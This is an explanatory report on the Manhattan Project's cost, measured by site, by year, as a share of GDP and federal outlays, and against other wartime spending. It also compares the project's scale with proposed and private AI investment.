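# The size of the Manhattan Project in money, workers and share of the US economy, and how AI investment compares

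## What was the Manhattan Project, and how can its size be measured?

The Manhattan Project was the American program that, with British help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army ran it through the Manhattan Engineer District. It cost about two billion in 1940s dollars, and nearly all of the work took place between 1942 and 1945.

### From a committee to an industry

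In December 1938 scientists in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Physicists elsewhere soon saw that each split might set off others in a chain reaction and release enough energy for a bomb. One of them, Leo Szilard, wrote a warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. Roosevelt responded by setting up an advisory committee on uranium, which first met that October and worked on a very small scale. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Energy Department's official history, puts the government's first outlay at $6,000, in February 1940, when private foundations were still paying for most of the research.

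Work sped up after a British report argued in July 1941 that a bomb could be built in time to affect the war, and after the attack on Pearl Harbor that December. In the summer of 1942 the Army's Corps of Engineers took over building the production plants. It set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August, with offices in New York, and in September the Army gave command of the whole effort to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants and $500 million to start on them, although nobody had yet shown that any of the processes would work at that scale.

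The work eventually spread over hundreds of sites, but three of them dominated:

- Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235, the rare form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.
- Hanford, Washington, produced plutonium, a newly discovered element that can also fuel a bomb, in large nuclear reactors.
- Los Alamos, New Mexico, was the laboratory where scientists designed and built the bombs themselves.

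The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* explains that the government pursued two routes to an atomic bomb, uranium and plutonium, because neither was sure to succeed. Both did. The Army tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki three days later. Japan announced its surrender on 14 August. By the end of the year, more than 200,000 people had died as a direct result of the bombings.

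The District continued for more than a year after the war. Groves shut down some of the Oak Ridge equipment, kept Hanford's reactors running and had Los Alamos build up a stockpile. In July 1946 his organization exploded two more bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. On 1 January 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over.

The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the program to produce a bomb began only in late 1942, although popular accounts often start the project in 1939. The early committees, he says, were trying to find out whether a bomb was possible at all. His spending figures support this distinction. The government spent around $15 million on fission research from 1939 to 1941, about as much as the Army spent in six days in 1944, when it averaged $2.5 million a day. Because the early research accounted for less than 1% of the total cost, the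 choice of start date has little effect on that total. It has a larger effect on the yearly average, which falls by more than a third if the same total is spread over 1939 to 1946 instead of 1942 to 1946.

### Why "how big was it?" has several answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in the Manhattan Project's size. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculates that the Manhattan Project's share of the economy in its costliest year, 0.4%, would now come to about $122 billion. Private companies are already building AI data centers on a scale that invites the comparison, and whether their effort is larger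 depends heavily on which figures are compared.

The Manhattan Project's cost can be measured in nominal or constant dollars. *Nominal dollars* are sums in the money of the year they were spent. *Constant dollars* are the same sums restated in the prices of one chosen year, using a price index that tracks how prices have risen. *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, reports spending of $1.89 billion in nominal dollars, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars.

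The choice of price index can substantially change the project's inflation-adjusted cost. Brookings multiplied the 1940s cost by more than eleven to convert it to 1996 dollars, while the Congressional Research Service multiplied it by only about ten to convert it to 2008 dollars in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Prices rose between 1996 and 2008, so the same index would have produced a larger multiplier for 2008, and the two must have used different indexes. A constant-dollar figure is hard to use without its base year and index.

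Constant dollars give a rough idea of what the same purchases would cost today, but they don't show how large a burden the spending was on the much smaller US economy of the 1940s. The usual way to measure that burden is to compare spending with *gross domestic product* (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. A project's *peak-year share* is its spending in its most expensive year divided by GDP that year. Its *cumulative cost* is everything spent on it from start to finish.

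One can also divide by *federal outlays*, the money the US government pays out in a fiscal year (its accounting year, which does not match the calendar year). This measures how much of the government's effort a project took up, as opposed to the country's. The two can come apart, because governments grow in wartime. The Congressional Research Service compared the bomb project with Apollo, the program that landed astronauts on the moon:

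| Measure | Manhattan Project | Apollo program |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cost, 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year, 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Peak-year share of federal outlays | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak-year share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Apollo was more than four times as large as the Manhattan Project, about twice as large, or the same size, depending on the measure. The last two rows differ because the government was much bigger relative to the economy during the war. The rounded percentages imply that federal outlays were roughly 40% of GDP in the Manhattan Project's peak year and about 18% in Apollo's.

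Sources also disagree about the bomb project's costliest year, with the Congressional Research Service saying 1946 and Brookings saying 1944. The earlier date is much more plausible. Wellerstein's chart of the District's monthly expenses shows them peaking around 1944 and dropping quickly after the fall of 1945, as one would expect once the plants were built and the war was over.

*Capital expenditure* is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and computer chips, as opposed to running costs such as wages and electricity. Spending figures for AI are often of this kind. The Manhattan Project's accounts have no such category and instead divide spending into "plant" and "operations". Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, notes that the official historians who published this split never defined it. He guesses that "plant" covers construction and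 other one-off purchases, and "operations" covers day-to-day labor and power. If he is right, "plant" is the closest category to capital expenditure in the 1940s figures, but the two match only roughly.

### A whole project against a single year

The most common mistake in comparing a project's size with the economy is to divide its cumulative cost by one year's GDP. Suppose a country produces 1,000 a year and spends 10 a year on a canal for four years. The canal takes 1% of the country's output each year. Dividing its total cost of 40 by a single year's GDP gives 4%, which makes the canal look four times as large as it was in any year. The overstatement comes entirely from the number of years, so eight years of spending at the same rate would give 8%, even though the canal would still take only 1% of output each year.

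The mistake can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the same country later spends 20 on a railway in a single year, with GDP still at 1,000. The railway's annual burden is 2% of GDP, twice the canal's 1%, but the faulty 4% figure makes the canal appear twice the size of the railway.

Real spending is rarely this even. If the canal had cost 5, 20, 10 and 5 in successive years, its cumulative cost would still be 40 and its average share still 1%, but its peak-year share would be 2%. Comparisons between projects should therefore use the same measure for each, either peak-year share or average share.

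Projections for AI are easy to misread in this way. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh has estimated that US investment in data centers and related infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. The *Wall Street Journal*'s report of the estimate, cited in Goddard's *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026), gives the yearly average as 3.6% of GDP. Berg and Ho reckon that $122 billion is 0.4% of GDP, which implies a yearly GDP of about $30 trillion, so the $10.3 trillion total is around a third of one year's GDP. Using that fraction as the yearly share would overstate it about ninefold. The 3.6% is the figure to compare with other projects' yearly shares, although most of the period still lies ahead, and EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) rightly calls it a scenario.

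The same mistake can happen in reverse. Saying that a company spends "several Manhattan Projects a year" compares one year of its spending with the bomb project's total over all its years. The arithmetic may be correct, but it is little help in judging which effort was larger relative to the economy of its time.

### Where the count stops

Published totals for the Manhattan Project differ partly because people use three different end dates.

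The fighting ended in **August 1945**. The Army Service Forces' *Statistical Review, World War II*, a digest of the Army's wartime supply figures, deliberately ends its series at 31 August 1945, the month-end nearest to Japan's formal surrender. August is therefore a sensible cutoff for comparing spending on the bomb with spending on tanks or artillery. Brookings uses it for that purpose and puts spending on the bomb up to then at $20 billion in 1996 dollars.

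The most detailed cost table breaks down spending by site through December 1945. Brookings and Wellerstein both reproduce it from the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. Its total is the $1.89 billion given above, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. The Brookings page also gives another total in 1996 dollars, which differs from this one by about 8%.

The Army handed the Manhattan Project over to the Atomic Energy Commission at the end of 1946. Groves had commissioned a classified history of the project in late 1944, and many of the figures in later books come from it. The Department of Energy has made all thirty-six volumes public as the *Manhattan District History*, with some passages still blacked out. The volume on priorities (Manhattan District, 1947) covers the period up to 31 December 1946, the eve of the transfer. The Congressional Research Service's nominal total of $2.2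 billion covers 1942 to 1946.

The total grows by about $300 million, or about a sixth, between the second date and the third. Writers sometimes confuse the dates. Gosling writes that Groves and his staff spent approximately $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", but the Congressional Research Service gives that sum for a period ending more than a year later. His figure is safer to read as a total to the end of 1946.

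December 1945 is the best of the three cutoffs for measuring the cost of making the first bombs. It is only four months after the end of the war, and there is a full breakdown of spending up to that date. The 1946 total covers what the Army spent on atomic weapons before it gave up control of them, which includes a year of peacetime stockpiling and the tests at Bikini. The choice of cutoff doesn't affect the peak-year share as long as the peak fell in 1944, before all three dates.

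Two counts can cover the same months and still leave out different parts of the project. The Manhattan District's volume on personnel also runs to 31 December 1946, but it excludes Los Alamos, whose history is in a separate book. A headcount from that volume alone would therefore omit the Los Alamos staff who built the bombs.

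## How much did it cost, and what did the money buy?

Brookings, Wellerstein and the Congressional Research Service all take cost figures from the same place, an appendix to the US Atomic Energy Commission's *History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission. Volume I*. This is the official history of the years 1939 to 1946, by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Its monthly accounts of the Manhattan Engineer District's spending give these yearly sums, in nominal dollars:

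| Year | Spent in the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | $16.1 million | $16.1 million |
| 1943 | $344.6 million | $360.7 million |
| 1944 | $939.4 million | $1,300.1 million |
| 1945 | $610.3 million | $1,910.4 million |
| 1946 | $281.0 million | $2,191.4 million |

Statista's *Manhattan Project monthly expenditure* gives the same total, $2.19 billion from August 1942 to the end of 1946, and shows that monthly spending peaked in mid-1944. The project spent the most in 1944, more than in 1945 and 1946 combined.

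The 1942 row is the least certain. In Wellerstein's graph of monthly spending, which he drew from the District's own history, the bar for August 1942 includes everything the government's research committees had spent before then. Hewlett and Anderson's 1942 figure looks too small to include both that spending and the Army's in its first months. But these sums are around 1% of the total, so the uncertainty makes little difference.

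### Which "two billion"?

The Manhattan Project's monthly costs through August 1945 add up to about $1.75 billion. Brookings gives a total of $20 billion in 1996 dollars for the same period. Dividing that by about 11.4, the factor Brookings used to convert nominal dollars in its site table, also gives about $1.75 billion.

By the end of December the monthly accounts had reached $1.91 billion, while the site table gives $1.89 billion for the same date. The difference of about $21 million, or 1%, is probably due to bookkeeping, and both figures round to $1.9 billion.

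When President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, he told the public that the country had spent $2 billion. That was about 14% more than the Army had paid out by the end of August. He may have been rounding up, or his staff may have counted money that the Army had promised to contractors but not yet paid. Spending didn't pass $2 billion until 1946.

### The bill, site by site

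The site table covers costs through the end of 1945, and Wellerstein also splits each site's cost into plant and operating costs. All sums are in millions of nominal dollars.

| Site or heading | Plant | Operating | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all facilities | 882.7 | 305.7 | 1,188.4 | 63% |
| – K-25, gaseous diffusion | 458.3 | 53.9 | 512.2 | 27% |
| – Y-12, electromagnetic separation | 300.6 | 177.0 | 477.6 | 25% |
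| – Headquarters and central utilities | 101.2 | 54.8 | 156.0 | 8% |
| – Clinton Laboratories | 11.9 | 15.0 | 26.9 | 1% |
| – S-50, thermal diffusion | 10.6 | 5.1 | 15.7 | 1% |
| Hanford | 339.7 | 50.4 | 390.1 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 20.8 | 82.6 | 103.4 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 37.2 | 36.9 | 74.1 | 4% |
| Research and development | 63.3 | 6.4 | 69.7 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 22.6 | 14.7 | 37.3 | 2% |
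| Heavy water plants | 15.8 | 11.0 | 26.8 | 1% |
| **Total** | **1,382.0** | **507.6** | **1,889.6** | **100%** |

Oak Ridge and Hanford, the two sites that made bomb material, accounted for 84% of the spending. Adding the heavy water plants and "special operating materials" (mostly uranium, but also refined graphite, fluorine and other supplies) brings the share to about 90%.

Both bomb materials are very hard to make in quantity. Only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, and it behaves almost exactly like the common form, uranium-238, in chemical reactions. Engineers therefore have to separate the two by their difference in mass, which is just over 1%. K-25 pumped a uranium gas against porous barriers, which the lighter molecules got through slightly more often. Each pass achieved almost nothing, so the plant repeated the step through thousands of stages. Y-12 used giant magnets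 to bend beams of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms curved more tightly and landed in a different collector. S-50 held a liquid uranium compound between a hot surface and a cold one, and the lighter form drifted toward the heat.

Hanford's reactors made plutonium by bombarding uranium-238 with neutrons. A ton of uranium yielded well under a kilogram of plutonium. Because the two are different elements, workers could separate them chemically, but the irradiated uranium was so radioactive that they had to do it by remote control from behind thick concrete.

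Los Alamos, the best-known part of the project, cost about as much as the whole project spent in an average month of 1944. Wellerstein argues from these figures that the bomb was more a feat of industrial production than of scientific research. He thinks the popular picture is skewed partly because the government could declassify the physics more easily than the engineering. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, made a similar point to Congress in 1945, saying that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

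### Building the plants and running them

Plant costs were $1.38 billion, or 73% of the total, and operating costs were $508 million. Plant's share varied widely by site, from 89% at K-25 and 87% at Hanford to only 63% at Y-12. K-25 was expensive to build, but gas flowed through it continuously once it was working, while Y-12 ran in batches and crews had to open the machines and scrape out the product between runs. By the end of 1945, Y-12 had cost more than three times as much to operate as K-25, partly because it had started work earlier.

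The Manhattan District History's *K25 Operations Supplement 1* identifies Y-12 and K-25 as the obvious places to look for savings, because they accounted for by far the greatest part of the District's plant operating costs. It puts their combined operating costs at about $153.5 million up to 30 June 1945. The site table gives $231 million for the same two plants by the end of December. If both figures define operating costs the same way, the plants cost about $13 million a month to run in the second half of the year.

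The site table lists research and development with $63.3 million of plant cost and only $6.4 million of operating cost, which looks wrong because research is mostly a matter of paying people. The two figures are unlikely to have been swapped, unless it happened before the totals were calculated, because both columns add up exactly as printed and neither would if the figures were exchanged. More likely, the Army's accountants treated the development of a process as part of the cost of the plant that would use it.

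Even if the figures were the wrong way round, plant cost would fall only from 73% of the total to 70%. The row matters more because the accountants may have counted research as "plant". If they did, the $1.38 billion covers somewhat more than a company would now report as capital expenditure.

### The price of several routes at once

According to Gosling, Roosevelt approved a full-scale gaseous diffusion plant, a full-scale plutonium plant, a smaller electromagnetic plant and heavy water production in December 1942, all to proceed at the same time. Groves's draft of the proposal recommended building full-scale reactors without building a pilot plant first.

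The three uranium enrichment plants, K-25, Y-12 and S-50, together cost just over $1 billion, or 53% of everything spent up to the end of 1945. The plutonium sites, Hanford and Clinton Laboratories (which had a small test reactor), cost $417 million, or 22%. In hindsight, the project could have skipped uranium enrichment, saved more than half of its money and still had the bombs it used at Trinity (the July 1945 test in New Mexico) and Nagasaki. Skipping plutonium instead would have saved less than a quarter and left only the Hiroshima bomb by August 1945.

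These sums overstate the waste, though. By 1945 managers had linked the three formerly rival enrichment plants in a chain, in which S-50 enriched the uranium slightly, K-25 enriched it further and Y-12 finished the job. Losing any one of them would have delayed the Hiroshima bomb. The plutonium route also came closer to failing than you would guess from its low price. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that plutonium would not work in the simple gun-type design they had planned for it, which fires one piece of bomb material into another. They had to develop a much harder design based on implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives. If that had failed, the uranium plants could still have supplied material for a bomb.

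The Manhattan Project spent $26.8 million on four heavy water plants, in British Columbia, West Virginia, Alabama and Indiana, that it never needed on a large scale. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a substance that slows neutrons down so that they are more likely to split uranium atoms. Hanford's reactors used graphite, but heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, does the same job. The Manhattan District History's *P9 Project* gives the program's purpose as supplying heavy water for making plutonium, and Wellerstein describes it as a back-up in case graphite proved unsuitable. Graphite worked, but the plants cost only about ten days' spending at the 1944 rate, which seems a reasonable price for protecting a $390 million investment at Hanford.

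### How the estimate grew

The early sums were tiny by comparison. Before the Army took over, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime science office, sent Roosevelt a list of research contracts. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* includes $12,000 for an experimental centrifuge, $50,000 for work toward a diffusion pilot plant and $400,000 for 30 tons of metal. One of the smallest contracts paid $5,000 to a Canadian smelting company, which later helped build the heavy water plants, for work on the electrolysis of water. Around the end of 1941, Bush thought the pilot-plant stage would cost four or five million dollars, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account of the project, written by Smyth.

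The Congressional Research Service reports that the original estimate for the whole project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Actual spending up to the end of 1944 was $1.3 billion, nearly nine times the estimate. The final total of $2.2 billion was about fifteen times the estimate, but it includes two more years of spending.

By December 1942 the estimated cost had risen to $400 million. Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that Bush gave Roosevelt this estimate in a letter of 16 December and admitted it was "a serious figure". According to Gosling, the report Bush submitted that day itemized $500 million. The lower number is safer because it comes from Bush's letter. Spending passed $400 million early in 1944, well before any plant had produced enough material for a bomb.

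The plan sent to Roosevelt also included separate cost estimates for the main plants, so we can see where the growth came from. The right-hand column gives the plant cost from the site table, excluding operations.

| Plant | Estimate, December 1942 | Plant cost to end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25) | $150 million | $458 million |
| Plutonium (Hanford) | $100 million | $340 million |
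| Electromagnetic (Y-12) | $10 million | $301 million |
| Heavy water | $20 million | $16 million |
| All four | $280 million | $1,114 million |

K-25 and Hanford each cost a little over three times the estimate, which is perhaps not very surprising for technologies that nobody had built at full scale, in wartime. Y-12 cost thirty times its estimate, mostly because the plan changed. The $10 million estimate was for a small plant producing 100 grams a day, which the planners already expected to enlarge during construction. Y-12 accounts for about a third of the $834 million by which the four plants together exceeded their estimates. The heavy water plants seem to have come in under budget.

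### Paying for it in secret

The officials running a public program would have had to go back to Congress and explain an overrun this large. Before the overrun, Bush had told Roosevelt that defending the project before an appropriations committee "would be ruinous to the essential secrecy", and the first money came from special funds that the president could spend at his discretion.

Those funds were not enough to pay for factories. In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* of 25 February 1945, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson explains that the Army took the money from appropriations for the Corps of Engineers and from a fund he supervised called "Expediting Production". When the War Department asked for more, its officials told a House subcommittee in secret session that they needed the large sums for an important project, which they described only in general terms. Shortform's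 *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress*, a summary of a podcast episode, describes $800 million hidden in one spending bill under the "expediting production" label. According to Groves, congressional leaders had in effect given the War Department a blank check in February 1944, while remaining "completely in the dark" about the project.

Two weeks before he wrote the memo, Patterson had asked another subcommittee for permission to move other War Department money into the Expediting Production fund. He told its members that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and declined to answer several other questions. They raised no objection. His number was about $100 million less than the monthly accounts show for the end of 1944, so he was either rounding down or using slightly outdated figures.

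Some members of Congress were less patient. There were rumors of waste and expensive housing. The Army had already refused to let Truman's Senate committee inspect the site at Pasco, Washington, near Hanford. Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson and Groves went to see Engel and two colleagues, and Patterson told them that he himself did not know what the project was. He later advised showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being", and letting a small, carefully chosen group of legislators visit the two main sites.

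Wellerstein argues that secrecy masked cost overruns, and the memo supports this. It is harder to say whether secrecy caused them. Most of the growth came from unproven technology and the decision to enlarge Y-12, and an open program would have faced both. A Congress that was paying for a world war might well have approved the money anyway, as the subcommittee did when it heard the figure of $1.2 billion. But secrecy left outsiders no opportunity to compare the bill with the original estimate and ask whether all the plants were still necessary.

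### What the total leaves out

The District's accounts do not cover everything the bombings required. The best-known omission is Project Silverplate, in which the Army Air Forces modified B-29 bombers to carry atomic bombs, trained the crews and supported the units on Tinian, the Pacific island from which they flew. Brookings puts the project's cost at $76 million from September 1943 to September 1945 and excludes that amount from its total.

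That $76 million is in 1996 dollars, like the other figures on its page, and a reply to a reader's question under Wellerstein's article confirms this. At Brookings's conversion rate, it is about $6.7 million in 1940s money. Adding the converted figure to the nominal total of $1.89 billion raises the total by about 0.4%, whereas adding the unconverted $76 million would wrongly raise it by 4%.

The Silverplate figure covers 46 aircraft and probably excludes the cost of building them. Wellerstein quotes a price of about $640,000 per B-29, so 46 would add some $29 million. Modifications, training and aircraft would then come to around $36 million, or 2% of the site table's total. Test drops of dummy bombs and operating the training base at Wendover, Utah, may add more, depending on how much of their cost the Silverplate figure already includes.

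British and Canadian spending is also missing, except where the District paid for work, as it did at the heavy water plant in British Columbia. Including it probably wouldn't change the total much. Large-scale plants made the American effort expensive, and Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that the British had no large-scale program in England. The accounts also leave out the value of the silver that the Army borrowed from the US Treasury for Y-12's magnets, because the Army had to return the metal.

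None of these omissions would move the total far from $2 billion. Counting through the end of 1946 instead of stopping in August 1945 adds about $440 million, more than ten times the cost of Silverplate and its aircraft.

### Cost per bomb

Brookings puts the average cost at $5 billion per device in 1996 dollars, or about $440 million in nominal dollars. It divides its $20 billion total by four devices: the Trinity test device, the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, and a bomb the United States did not use.

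Dividing the total cost by four bombs gives a correct average, but that average overstates the cost of making each bomb because most of the money went on factories that could keep producing. Hanford's first reactor was still making plutonium in the 1960s, after one long shutdown. If the war had lasted long enough for the Army to build eight bombs instead of four, the average cost per bomb would have fallen by almost half, even though each bomb would have taken as much material and labor as before.

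For most purposes, the more useful number is the marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of one more bomb once the plants exist. Wellerstein says that nobody at the time really kept track of it and that it is hard to reconstruct from the surviving accounts. The amount of material produced is also hard to establish. According to *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025), the relevant plutonium graph in the District's own history was still completely blacked out when the government released part of that volume in 2014.

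The site table does allow a rough upper limit on one part of the cost, Hanford's operating cost per bomb. Hanford cost $50.4 million to operate up to the end of 1945. Even if all of that had gone on plutonium for just the Trinity and Nagasaki bombs, it would come to only about $25 million per bomb, or 6% of the $440 million average. This is a large overestimate, because Hanford went on producing plutonium for months afterwards. Soon after the war, Hanford cost about $3.5 million a month to run. If it made enough plutonium for even one bomb a month, that would be less than 1% of the average. These figures exclude raw uranium and the work of making and assembling the bomb, but those costs would have to be enormous to bring the total near $440 million.

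The uranium bomb would cost more by any such calculation, because Y-12 was expensive to run and the Hiroshima design used its material wastefully. After the Trinity test, Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that they rework the uranium from the Hiroshima bomb into several implosion bombs, which would have cut the cost per bomb considerably. Groves refused because the change would have taken time and he wanted the bomb ready as soon as possible.

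## How large was it against the economy, the federal budget and the war?

In 1944, its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.42% of US GDP and about 1% of federal outlays. Its total cost was well under 1% of US spending on the war.

### The economy, year by year

The Manhattan Project spent $939.4 million in 1944, its peak year. That was 0.42% of US GDP, which was $224.4 billion that year according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, a copy of the official series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

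The other years work the same way. Spending is in millions of nominal dollars and GDP in billions.

| Calendar year | Project spending | GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 16.1 | 166.0 | 0.01% |
| 1943 | 344.6 | 203.1 | 0.17% |
| 1944 | 939.4 | 224.4 | 0.42% |
| 1945 | 610.3 | 228.0 | 0.27% |
| 1946 | 281.0 | 227.5 | 0.12% |

GDP hardly changed between 1944 and 1946, so the share fell because the project was spending less. Over all five years the share averaged 0.21%, half the peak. That average slightly understates the project's size, because the Army didn't take over until the middle of 1942. From 1943 to 1945 the average was 0.29%.

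If the 1944 accounts were wrong by 5% in either direction, the peak-year share would still be between 0.40% and 0.44%.

The Manhattan Project cost 0.22% of GDP from 1942 to 1944, far more than planned. The Congressional Research Service reports an original estimate of $148 million for those three years, which would have been about 0.025% of GDP.

The peak is higher when measured by month. In August 1944, the costliest month, the project spent $111.4 million. Twelve months at that pace would have cost $1.34 billion, or 0.6% of GDP. The project never spent that much in any twelve months, so the 0.6% is comparable to another program's costliest month scaled up to a full year, but not to another program's actual yearly share of GDP.

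Spending was fastest while success was still very uncertain. Gosling describes trouble at all three of the biggest plants in the summer of 1944, when costs had reached $100 million a month. Y-12 was having startup problems, K-25 still lacked a usable barrier, and Hanford did not have enough of the uranium slugs that fueled its reactors. The peak-year share therefore measures what the country was willing to spend before it knew whether any of the plants would succeed.

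The war boom made the project easier to afford than it would have been a few years earlier. Adjusted for inflation, US output was 92% higher in 1944 than in 1939, according to DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (GDP) (line 1)*. In an economy of 1939's size, the project would have taken about 0.8% of GDP for the same labor and materials, rather than the 0.42% it actually took in 1944, its peak year.

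### Where "almost 1% of GDP" comes from

In every year in the table, spending on the Manhattan Project was well below the figure of almost 1% of GDP that people often cite. Even the busiest month, scaled up to a year, reached only 0.6%.

The larger figure comes from dividing the project's total cost by a single year's GDP, the same mistake as with the canal. The full $2.19 billion is 0.96% of GDP in 1946, and the rounded figure of $2 billion is 0.88% of GDP in 1945. Both percentages are more than twice the project's peak-year share of GDP and more than four times its yearly average.

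The figure is valid as a total for the whole project. The five yearly shares add up to 0.99%, equivalent to about 1% of one year's output.

A program can cost much more than the Manhattan Project in total and still take a smaller share of GDP in its peak year. The Congressional Research Service also looked at federal research on energy technology, which cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars between 1974 and 2008, more than five times its figure for the bomb. But that spending was spread over 35 fiscal years, and in the peak year it was 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

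Some of the confusion may come from an accurate Congressional Research Service figure, which puts the project at 1.0% of federal outlays in its peak year. Mistaking that for 1% of the economy overstates the project's share of the economy by more than a factor of two.

### The federal budget, and a date that doesn't fit

The Congressional Research Service puts the Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year at 0.4% of GDP and 1.0% of federal outlays, and a note to its table gives that year as 1946. But the yearly accounts in the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, the source of the Service's spending figures, show that the project spent more than three times as much in 1944 as in 1946.

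The other half of the calculation can be checked as well, because the Congressional Research Service names its source for GDP and outlays. It used the Office of Management and Budget's *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2009, Historical Tables*. Those tables go by fiscal year, which in the 1940s ran from 1 July to 30 June and took its name from the year in which it ended. Dividing each calendar year's project spending by the figures for the fiscal year of the same number gives this:

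| Year | Share of GDP | Share of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 0.191% | 0.44% |
| 1944 | 0.449% | 1.03% |
| 1945 | 0.276% | 0.66% |
| 1946 | 0.126% | 0.51% |

Only the 1944 figures round to both published percentages, so the Congressional Research Service almost certainly used 1944 for its calculation and printed the wrong year in the note. Perhaps someone copied the last year of the project instead.

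The published shares of 1.0% of federal outlays and 0.4% of GDP cannot both be for 1946, whatever the project spent that year. Federal outlays in fiscal 1946 were $55.2 billion, about a quarter of GDP, so a program that took 1.0% of outlays would have taken about 0.25% of GDP. In fiscal 1944, outlays were about 44% of GDP, so 1.0% of outlays would have been roughly 0.4% of GDP, as published.

The project took 1.02% of federal outlays in calendar 1944. These shares mix calendar and fiscal years, as calendar 1944 covers the second half of fiscal 1944 and the first half of fiscal 1945. Outlays were almost the same in both fiscal years, at $91.3 billion and $92.7 billion, so averaging them barely changes the result.

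The monthly accounts also allow an estimate of the project's spending by fiscal year. They show cumulative spending of $1.30 billion at the end of 1944, about $1.75 billion at the end of August 1945 and $1.91 billion at the end of that year. Spending was therefore about $56 million a month in the first eight months of 1945 and $160 million in total over the last four. For the other years, the assumptions are that spending in 1944 and 1946 was split evenly between the two halves of the year, and that two-thirds of the 1943 spending came in the second half, as construction sped up.

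| Fiscal year | Estimated spending | Share of GDP | Share of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | $0.70 billion | 0.33% | 0.77% |
| 1945 | $0.81 billion | 0.36% | 0.87% |
| 1946 | $0.41 billion | 0.19% | 0.75% |

On this estimate, spending peaked in fiscal 1945, which ran from July 1944 to June 1945. Fiscal 1944 was close behind, and a different guess about 1943 would narrow the gap. Fiscal 1946 could not have been the peak, because even if the Army had spent its entire 1946 budget for the project in the first six months, the fiscal-year total would have been only about $550 million.

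The peak share is lower by fiscal year than by calendar year because the fiscal year began on 1 July, in the middle of the busiest period. Calendar 1944 is therefore a better basis for the peak-year share.

The project peaked while federal outlays were close to their wartime maximum, not in 1946, the first full year of peace, when the government was shrinking rapidly. After 1944 the project's share of outlays fell more slowly than its share of GDP, because the rest of the government was cutting spending too.

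The project took only one percent of federal outlays because the war had expanded the budget tenfold, from $9.1 billion in 1939 to $91 billion in 1944. Its 1944 spending alone would have been a tenth of the 1939 budget. Its small share of the wartime budget probably helped the War Department hide it from most of Congress.

### Next to the rest of the war

In a comment under Wellerstein's article on the project's cost, Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, cited a Pentagon fact sheet that put the total cost of the Second World War to the United States at $288 billion. Wellerstein replied that about $7 of every $1,000 the country spent on the war went to the bomb.

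His $7 figure is based on a rounded cost of $2 billion. Counting only the $1.75 billion spent by August 1945 gives about $6. Counting everything spent to the end of 1946 gives nearly $8, although that total includes some peacetime work. The share is between 0.6% and 0.8% in all three cases.

Brookings puts the cost of the war at about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars. Dividing by 11.4, the factor it used for the bomb, gives $289 billion, so it seems to have started from much the same total as the Pentagon. As another rough check, federal outlays from fiscal 1942 to fiscal 1945 totaled $298 billion, most of it for the war. The project's share is almost the same whether the war cost $290 billion or $300 billion.

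Comparing the bomb's cost with that of other weapons gives a better sense of its scale. Brookings lists the cost of several groups of weapons in 1996 dollars, using the Army Service Forces' figures for 1942 to 1945. The table below also converts these to 1940s dollars with the same factor of 11.4. The B-29 figure comes from Wellerstein, and the table converts it from 1940s dollars to 1996 dollars.

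| Item | Billions of 1996 dollars | Billions of nominal dollars | Compared with the bomb project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tanks | 64 | 5.6 | 3.2 times |
| B-29 bomber, research and production | 34 | 3.0 | 1.7 times |
| Artillery other than heavy field guns | 33.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 times |
| Conventional bombs, mines and grenades | 31.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 times |
| Small arms, without ammunition | 24 | 2.1 | 1.2 times |
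| **Atomic bomb, to August 1945** | **20** | **1.75** | **1** |
| Heavy field artillery | 4 | 0.35 | 0.2 times |

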